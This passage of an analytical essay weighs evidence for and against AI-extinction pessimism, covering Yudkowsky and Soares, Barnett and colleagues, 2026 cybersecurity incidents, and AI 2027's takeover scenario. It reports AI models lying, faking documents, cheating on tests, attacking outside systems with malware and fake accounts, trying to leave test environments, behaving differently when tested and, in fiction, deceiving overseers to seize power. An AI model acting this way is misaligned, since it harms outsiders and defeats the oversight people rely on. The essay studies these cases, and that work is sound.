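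### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from real systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six examples:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic believed that the version it released in May 2025 behaved roughly like other models.
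2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks, for example by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. One user found that it apologised when caught and then cheated in less obvious places.
4. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
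5. ChatGPT began to flatter users and agree with them to an extreme degree after an update.
6. Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, which Yudkowsky and Soares link to cases of psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe these cases fit a theory of "alien drives", in which a model has strange motives that lead it to be helpful only under ordinary conditions. The rival theory is that companies can easily make AI nice. Both theories predict that a model will be helpful in a normal conversation, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for differences in unusual and stressful situations.

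Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are human failings. The only comparison they spell out is with Hitler, a real person who was antisemitic, but people also blackmail, cheat in exams and flatter the powerful. They conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead, and add that such behaviour is rare.

The six cases give little reason to prefer one of these theories over another. Language models learn from human writing, so their misconduct would probably look human whatever caused it. People also behave in so many ways that "human drives" could explain almost any misconduct, and Barnett and colleagues find the same fault in the pessimists' theory.

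Behaviour that no human would show is a better test. Yudkowsky and Soares mention pairs of chatbots that drifted into gibberish when left to talk to each other, and a Claude model that kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them. These examples count against the idea that models are simply like people, although the Claude model may have had an ordinary aim and misunderstood how to achieve it.

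The sixth case is more informative because it shows a gap between what a model knows and what it does. ChatGPT could explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them over hours of conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the model may have lost access to what it knew. Either way, teaching the model what is right was not enough to make it act on it.

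An AI with human drives would not necessarily be safe, either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues wrote that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares should accept a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans, because they seem to favour making humans more intelligent. But people vary a great deal morally, and the examples of AI behaviour, which include blackmail, cheating and Nazism, do not suggest that AI will resemble the best people.

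The rarity of these failures shows that most people can use AI safely today, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way. But they chose their six cases for being bad, and they note that Claude appears so often because Anthropic does more of this kind of testing than its competitors. The list therefore can't show how common alien drives are.

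### Testing a theory against its rivals

Whether a theory can be tested depends on which rival it is compared with. For example, three observers might disagree about a dog sitting in a burning room. The first predicts that the fire will grow and kill the dog, the second that the fire will soon go out, and the third that the fire will grow but the dog will somehow survive. A few minutes of watching will show whether the first or the second is right. But the first and third expect the same things until the end, so nothing before then can favour either. If the third observer calls the first one's theory unfalsifiable, the same complaint applies to his own.

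Pessimists have had many opponents like the second observer, who thought that powerful AI was impossible or centuries away. In 2007 Yudkowsky's institute published an essay suggesting that a sufficiently intelligent AI could earn money, charm people and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In November 2026 AI helped to prove it. The proof supports the pessimists against people who doubted that AI would become so capable, but not against Barnett and colleagues, whose company aims to automate all human labour. The prediction was also safe, because if AI had failed to prove the hypothesis by now, Yudkowsky could have said that a later system would.

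Some pessimists also want credit for predicting the particular ways AI now misbehaves. A commenter under the Mechanize essay replied that researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 1998, before Yudkowsky's institute existed, two researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

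The example of the fire shows that pessimists aren't alone in holding a view that can't be falsified against one particular rival, but this doesn't excuse their confidence. If an astronomer were 99% sure that an asteroid would hit the Earth in ten years, we would expect her to know where in the sky it would be tonight. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence will kill everyone must also claim to know a lot about how training shapes minds, and should be able to use that knowledge to make some surprising predictions about today's AI.

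Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that some predictions are easy, such as their example that an ice cube in hot water will melt. But we trust that prediction because the theory of heat behind it has passed many other tests. Another commenter defended the pessimists by saying that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems. That possibility is a good reason to worry about those dangers before anyone has seen them, but not to be nearly certain of them.

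### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Most of the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list took place in conversations or invented scenarios. In 2026 AI agents also attacked outsiders' computer systems. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

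Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. By September the company had changed its view. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system. When the researchers made the situation look more real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that the situation was real.

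Anthropic found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 by Mythos 5, which would leave only one among the 79 runs by other models. In the most serious case, as AISI (2026) described it, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software maintainer and used fake accounts to press them to accept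 it. No real harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of re-creating the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

To a pessimist, this looks like the ChatGPT case again, because the model can recognise harm and causes it anyway. Mowshowitz took a similar view of OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he wrote that the company wrongly thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic".

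Barnett and colleagues published their essay before these incidents, but their theory can easily account for them. People readily convince themselves of whatever suits them. Barnett and colleagues also named reward hacking as one of the more plausible future risks, because it already occurred in existing systems. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models tried to leave their test environments more often than others.

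Anthropic also suggests that, because much of Claude's training takes place in simulations, a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This explanation requires neither alien nor human drives. It could account for why Mythos 5 misread the evidence, but not for why it considered aggressive actions acceptable in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its situation is not real.

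Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulated versions of such situations, using an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system.

| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs in which it tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
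| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both camps can find support in these results. Attempts to leave the test environment became much rarer, and Mythos 5.1 made none. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, but more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models.

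It is also unclear why the newer models did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved the newer models or they recognised that they were being tested. The optimists can point to some real progress if training was the reason, but if the models recognised the test, their scores are weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere. The same doubt applies to a more reassuring AISI result. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

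### Whether good behaviour carries over

The optimists' case depends on alignment training working in situations that developers did not foresee. Researchers can study this on a small scale by training a model in one setting and testing it in a very different one.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to give people advice on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores, but the models did no better on separate audits.

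This is good evidence against the idea that training can only teach a model to imitate its examples. It fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that "You do get what you train for", with the qualification that the training most like the test taught the models to pass it, while less direct training had a broader effect. Developers who don't know which kind they are using could easily mistake one result for the other.

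Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered an earlier finding of this sort. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they write that a language model switches easily between characters and may talk about ethics as one of them and ignore it as another. They think what matters is what drives the machinery that chooses the character. On their view, the training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment could have made a well-behaved character appear more often without changing that machinery. Watching the character behave well can't rule this out. But if it is true, the character should give way to another under some conditions, and researchers can look for those conditions.

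In another encouraging result from Anthropic's September assessment, researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting that it has failed. The researchers then graded the copy for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 5.2 before the extra training and 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

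Anthropic could have released a model with more of this training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. It chose the one without because staff found it much more usable and the two differed only slightly in safety tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. Optimists can argue that the company has found the cause of part of the problem and knows how to reduce it. Pessimists can reply that the tests before release failed to show how much the choice mattered, and that commercial pressure will be at least as strong the next time the company faces one like it.

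Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over and others don't, but it suggests that their best result is not yet typical. A pessimist would be reminded of the barn painter, whose motives match its training only while its surroundings resemble those it was trained in, while an optimist would see an engineering problem with at least one partial solution.

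Lindsey also reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this work, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. If they improve, researchers may be able to study the internal processes that worry Yudkowsky and Soares instead of guessing at them from behaviour.

Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably fix the particular faults behind its four incidents, but it also describes aligning extremely powerful future models as an unsolved technical challenge. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite the first statement in support of their view, and Yudkowsky and Soares the second.

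### How far one incident should move a belief

Suppose there are only two theories. The pessimists' theory gives a 0.6 probability that some AI system will cause a serious incident this year, and the optimists' theory gives 0.4. If an incident happens, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the pessimists' theory. For someone who began at 20%, it is:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

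The starting figure is the median concerned participant's final estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, used here as a stand-in for the degree of belief in the pessimists' theory. The median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%, which the same calculation raises to only 0.18%. The table also shows how the estimate would change after a year without an incident and after several independent incidents.

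| Starting belief | No incident | One incident | Five incidents | Ten incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

After ten incidents, the first person is nearly sure of the pessimists' theory while the second still thinks it very unlikely, and neither has made a mistake. In practice, ten incidents would be weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they would not be independent. Four Claude models that share much of their training and fail in tests built by the same firm provide something closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

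People can also disagree about the 0.6 and the 0.4, so two people who start with the same belief and read the same assessment can reach very different conclusions. A pessimist might say that the incidents of 2026 had a probability of 0.9 on her theory and 0.3 on the other, which would raise a 20% belief to 43%. Someone persuaded by Barnett and colleagues might think that human drives made the incidents just as likely as alien ones would. The incidents would then be no evidence for either theory, and the belief would stay at 20%.

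The rule also applies to good news. A person who would go from 20% to 27% after an incident has to go down to 14% after a year without one. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, but write that a model's friendly words are "not very much evidence" about what is inside it. These two positions can be consistent. Suppose some kind of misbehaviour has a 2% chance of appearing each month if their theory is right, and a 1% chance if the other theory is right. Someone who gives their theory a 20% chance should raise that to 33% if the misbehaviour appears, but lower it only to 19.8% after a month without it.

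Quiet months would still add up, and a hundred of them would lower the belief to about 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this only if their theory predicts good behaviour as strongly as the optimists' theory does. They do claim this for ordinary conversations, so millions of harmless chats don't change their view. But they can't claim it for the unusual situations from which they took their six cases. If models keep behaving well in such situations, with no sign that they have recognised the situation as a test, the pessimists should become less confident.

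### Observations that would separate the theories

Hidden aims would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists' theory than reckless work on an assigned task. Suppose researchers could reliably read a model's internal activity and found the same unintended goal in it during unrelated tasks, and the model worked towards that goal when it had good reason to think nobody was watching. This would be hard to explain by ordinary human failings or badly designed training tasks. If such a finding were 20 times as likely under the pessimists' theory as otherwise, it would raise a 20% belief in that theory to 83%. The sceptic's 0.12% would rise only to about 2.3%, though that is a far larger change than any single incident of the kind seen so far could justify.

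It would also help to test models in situations their developers have never seen. An outside group could invent new situations every year and keep them secret until it had tested each company's latest model. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer as developers correct its faults, so they should expect misbehaviour to decline in these situations as well as in the ones companies train for. If alien drives lie behind the good behaviour, behaviour should improve mainly in the situations companies have trained for. The tests would be most useful on models trained to work alone for long periods, because pessimists expect dangerous goals to develop in those models. They would be much less useful on a model that could detect it was being tested.

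Neither the Mechanize essay nor the list of six cases names a result that would change its authors' minds. Barnett and colleagues imply that "specific evidence" of hidden malice would matter to them, but they don't say what would count as such evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since AI may have changed itself by then or a new method may have replaced today's. They may be right, but this argument lets them discount any encouraging result in advance. It also makes their six cases less relevant, since those come from language models too.

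Both camps could commit themselves by publishing probabilities before the results come in, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration did, or by betting. Under the Mechanize essay, two commenters discussed how a pessimist could bet on catastrophe when winnings would be worthless afterwards. Their answer was for the optimist to pay $1,000 up front and receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of global share prices, if the money still mattered by then. The optimist's main worry was that the pessimist might not repay him, a risk he put at about 25%, far above his estimate of the risk of extinction. Repayment would show only that no catastrophe had come by 2034, which would not surprise a pessimist who expected superintelligence in 2040.

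## Good and bad futures written out in detail

Writers on both sides of the dispute have also written event-by-event accounts of how advanced AI could turn out. Tyler Cowen's complaint that long discussion of the far future makes people pessimistic applies to these accounts too. In his Marginal Revolution post, he argues that people who imagine the future from scratch can make the case for ruin in one word, "boom!", but find it hard to see how a good world fits together.

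The Forecasting Research Institute's debates are some evidence that discussion need not make people more afraid. After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics had barely changed their views and the concerned participants were less worried. But the participants were arguing with opponents, and Cowen has in mind people who argue themselves into fear. His other claim, that ruin is easier to describe than success, can be compared with what people have written.

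### Two extinctions

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that starts a plague and takes over the world. The plague doesn't kill everyone at once, because Sable still needs people to keep its computers running. So many workers fall ill or die that the survivors hand more and more of their work to AI systems. People die out only after Sable has machines that can operate without them.

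Yudkowsky and Soares say in *One Extinction Scenario* that their story isn't a prediction. They explain that they wrote it because stories can persuade people in ways that dry argument can't, and they warn readers not to fixate on it. Where they could, they gave several options for what happens next, to show that the other options don't lead to good outcomes either.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes extinction in much more detail. By the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Its staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5's copies think so fast that the first half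 of 2028 is equivalent to a century for them. They also run the economy very well, and people who predicted disaster are mocked.

America and China then build up huge stocks of new weapons on the advice of their secretly misaligned AIs. In 2029 the same AIs propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to help both nations flourish but serves the two AIs that designed it. Consensus-1 cures most diseases and ends poverty. But in mid-2030, when its factories need the land that people live on, it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms until it triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Afterwards Consensus-1 keeps some human-like creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" and are engineered to approve of everything it does.

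Cowen is right that the destruction takes few words, since the killing fills only a few sentences. But most of the race ending describes a rich and peaceful world that seems to have solved its problems, and writing it required making that world coherent.

### The same world with a different AI

The writers began with the race ending. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind. Then they went back to the autumn of 2027 and wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. The AI Futures Project says in a note that this was harder because the writers had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

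This supports Cowen to some extent, but it is always harder to write towards a fixed ending than to follow the story wherever it leads. Someone who began with a well-aligned AI and careful governments might have found extinction harder to reach. The hopeful ending is also no vaguer than the race ending. It goes through most of 2028 month by month, while the race ending covers that year in one chapter.

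In the slowdown ending, a committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately about their past work. The copies tell contradictory lies. It turns out that Agent-4 had discovered how to read the inner workings of AI systems and was hiding this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

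The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and catch it plotting. Researchers try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts to see what went wrong, and have an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. A later version, Safer-4, is superintelligent by April.

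From there, the two endings are surprisingly alike:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| America's leading AI | Agent-5, secretly misaligned | Safer-4, aligned |
| China's leading AI | Secretly misaligned | Secretly misaligned |
| What the two AIs do | Make a secret bargain | Make a secret bargain, which Safer-4 reports to the White House |
| The public treaty | Both countries adopt Consensus-1 | Both countries adopt Consensus-1 |
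| Life in 2029 | Cures, no poverty, a generous basic income | Cures, no poverty, a generous basic income |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills everyone | China becomes a democracy and people begin to settle the solar system |

Both stories contain the same sentence, with only the AI's name changed, saying that AIs in government handle job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. An ordinary citizen in 2029 could not tell which story she was in. The endings differ because the American AI is aligned in only one of them, and optimists and pessimists already disagree about whether AI will be aligned.

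In the story, researchers have about two months to solve a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to solving. The AI Futures Project admits that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and calls it a best guess about how people could "muddle through", not a recommendation. Even in the story, AIs write most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the researchers know that if they are wrong, they will find out too late.

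It is also unclear how good the good ending is. The committee still controls the AIs in 2030, and *AI 2027* says it might hand power back to Congress and the public or keep it forever. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to a later interview with Kokotajlo, describes the two endings more darkly, as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Unlike a story of extinction, a story of success has to explain who will be in charge afterwards and what will stop them from abusing their position.

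### Amodei's hopeful decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known hopeful account by the head of an AI company, Amodei (2024) argues that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after its arrival. The essay covers five areas by topic and doesn't tell a story. He thinks AI could cure most diseases and lengthen life, treat mental illness, help poor countries grow faster, and strengthen democratic institutions. The fifth area is what would give people's lives meaning. He adds that the benefits will reach everyone only if people deliberately work to share them.

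All of this assumes that people develop powerful AI well and keep it relatively well controlled, as the blogger madplay explains in *Dario Amodei’s 《Machines of Loving Grace》*. Amodei therefore begins after alignment has succeeded, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's story begins with an AI whose alignment has already failed. Someone can find Amodei's picture convincing given its starting point and still put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Someone else can believe that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity as Sable does and still expect developers to build an aligned one.

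Amodei also keeps his tone sober. The AI Futures Project calls his essay commendable but notes that he tries to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and tells people who expect even wilder progress to "touch grass". It expects important people to still be saying such things once the AI he describes exists. Writers who want officials to take a good future seriously have a reason to leave out its strangest parts, so hopeful accounts may describe less than their authors actually expect.

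Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the opposite approach in July 2026 with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario that they call "a recommendation, not a prediction". It follows the world year by year to 2040, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander complains, much like Cowen, that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". He also explains that Kokotajlo and his colleagues assume America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they realistically might. The scenario shows that people can describe a good future at length, but it isn't evidence that governments would choose so wisely.

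### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thinks *AI 2027* is hard to evaluate because it is such a smooth story. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she says readers can't easily tell which of the scenario's details its authors would stand behind. Her interviewer, Jessica Dai, suspects that if a predicted event didn't happen on time, the authors would reply that the general trend was still right.

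AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The revenue prediction was closer, with OpenAI's revenue running at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions also held up, though the scenario had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was no more than about two months.

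They then used the 65% figure to revise their dates. The scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, 21 months becomes about 32, so the climb would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the climb between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By the summer, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the speed at 70–90%. Some of this improvement came from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly. The update also reported a clear miss. In the scenario, China's government pools the country's AI research in mid-2026 and builds a giant computing centre at a nuclear power plant, but as far as the project could tell, nothing like this had happened.

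Dai's suspicion was partly right, because this method counts a late event as slower progress and leaves the story unchanged. It does allow for failure, since the forecasters say they also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely". They haven't said how many misses like the one on China would count as a different direction.

Their own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They moved the dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its summer update.

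This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers only the part of the story that both endings share. The endings separate in the autumn of 2027, so nothing that has happened so far favours one over the other. The AI Futures Project says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because that part relied heavily on extending existing trends. For the later period, its forecasters had to guess the strategy of AI systems cleverer than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

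### Why detail misleads

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine, even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors wanted their story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail.

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true, but readers often treat detail as a reason to believe it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario couldn't happen without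 a suspension of relations. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the scenario easier to imagine.

Detail can also make people too sceptical. A reader who finds insect-sized poison drones ridiculous may dismiss all of *AI 2027*, but an AI could take over without them. Some details affect the outcome more, such as the size of OpenBrain's lead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project wrote another version in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, as the real companies seemed to be, and questioned whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down so easily.

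Huang complains that *AI 2027* reduces the future to two extremes and makes the fate of humanity depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. *AI 2027* says that many other branches were explored, and it invites readers to write their own. But a reader who sees only two endings may well conclude that no others are possible, or that the two are about equally likely. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, ranging from a collapse of interest in AI to an intelligence explosion. It aims to help governments find policies that would work reasonably well in all five, without having to decide which one will happen.

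### Many paths to one ending

A story that depends on ten steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of coming true. This applies whether the story ends in extinction by Consensus-1, in the slowdown ending or in some other hopeful future.

The ending can still be much more likely than the story. The other 89% of the probability covers paths that nobody has written out. If 90% of that probability also leads to extinction, the total chance of extinction is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.9, or about 91%. If only 10% does, the total is about 20%. The story contributes 11 points in both cases, and the rest depends on what one assumes about the other paths.

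Yudkowsky and Soares say that the ending is easy to predict and that many paths lead to it. An optimist can answer that many paths avoid it. Ordinary training might be good enough, a near miss might frighten governments into acting, or the first misaligned systems might be too weak to win. She can also add up the paths that lead to flourishing, since a hopeful story with an 11% chance of coming true may be one of thousands that end about as well.

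Neither of them can settle this by writing more stories, because authors choose which alternatives to include. They need a reason why different paths would lead to the same outcome. In the race ending, the reason is that Agent-5 is misaligned and cleverer than everyone who might stop it, so it hardly matters whether it uses a sham treaty, blackmail or a war. In the slowdown ending, an aligned superintelligence keeps steering events towards a good result, so changing the date of an election or the terms of the treaty would probably not matter much. Paths converge in both stories because a very capable AI is steering events towards an outcome that depends on its goals.

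### Why good futures sound unappealing

Even a coherent vision of a good future may not appeal to people. Holden Karnofsky collected descriptions of ideal societies, wrote some himself and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-rated one described a world in which technology has made everyone rich and people may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with others.

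Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, gives three reasons that descriptions of utopia put readers off. A world without conflict sounds dull, because people get much of their satisfaction, friendship and humor from difficulties. A detailed account usually describes one way of life, which sounds oppressive if everyone has to live it. And anything very different from the present feels alien. More abstract descriptions avoid some of these problems but are hard to picture. Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, finds a similar trade-off. "Concrete" utopias tend to resemble a slightly altered present and underestimate how much better life could be, while "sublime" ones, which stress that we can't understand a perfect future, can lose their substance and emotional appeal.

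The slowdown ending has these problems. Its citizens have cures, clean cities and flying cars, but many of them drift into consumerism under a superintelligent surveillance system, and some readers would not want to live there. Amodei's essay is easier to like because much of it describes the present world without things that nearly everyone hates. Karnofsky's survey suggests why this works, since single features such as "no one goes hungry" scored at least 4.5, well above any complete world. The mildest example in his *Visualizing Utopia* is today's world without cancer, which is hardly inspiring, but almost nobody would object to it.

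None of this makes a good future less likely. Karnofsky thinks that a description of today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, although life is probably much better now. People built the modern world one change at a time, without an overall design. They kept many of the changes they liked and got used to things that would have shocked their ancestors. A medieval monk might have been unable to imagine a good twenty-first century, but that would not have been evidence against one.

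Karnofsky's argument explains why good futures sound unattractive and why this is no evidence against them, but it doesn't show that one will happen, so it answers only part of what Cowen says. The slow improvement he describes also depends on people surviving and being able to reverse mistakes, and pessimists expect a misaligned superintelligence to make that impossible. Karnofsky calls his confidence "faith in the unseen" and says it is far from certain that all will go well.

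Someone can also give catastrophe a low probability without knowing what will happen instead. Suppose she gives it a 5% chance and spreads the other 95% over a thousand different futures, none with a chance above 0.1%. Catastrophe is then the most likely single entry on her list, because she has grouped all its versions together, and it is probably the easiest to describe. She should still expect something else to happen. If a pessimist asks what, she can admit she doesn't know and keep her estimate at 5%. She does need a reason for that estimate, and not knowing what else would happen isn't one. She may also think that a 5% chance, or even 1%, is high enough to justify strong action.

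A company building AI has less excuse for having no picture of success. The AI Futures Project says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, which depends on luck and narrow escapes. It asks them to write down what they are really aiming for, even in only ten pages.

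## Routes to a good outcome and how each camp defends its own

Most writing about AI risk explains how AI could destroy humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), ask instead how humanity could survive. They begin with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

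1. Scientists never find out how to build AI that powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
4. Some powerful AI would destroy people if it could, but they reliably detect it and switch it off.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI governs but lets people run their own lives, although others would call that a permanent loss of control. They consider the next few thousand years, so a route has to keep working for far longer than most forecasts cover.

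Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive AI should say which story of survival they believe. In their view, these stories are speculative, like the stories of an AI takeover that sceptics often dismiss for that reason.

### Objections to the four routes

Some people doubt that superintelligence is possible, or even that the word makes sense, because they think intelligence consists of many abilities rather than one quantity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI could be dangerous without superintelligence. Millions of AIs with ordinary human ability might defeat people by sheer numbers if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Other sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that companies will run out of human writing to train them on. Even if they are right, this route requires the limit to last for thousands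 of years, and someone could invent a better method within a few decades. The argument about planning is also weaker now that models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

A ban faces different problems. Governments would have to agree that AI threatens everyone's survival, give up its commercial and military benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. They would also have to decide what to forbid. A ban on anything more capable than today's systems would be hard to define, while a ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would outlaw much harmless software. Cappelen and colleagues think the most plausible cause of a ban is an accident. It would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on a detail that engineers could fix. Deadly accidents don't always lead to bans. The Hindenburg disaster ended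 the age of passenger airships, but cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

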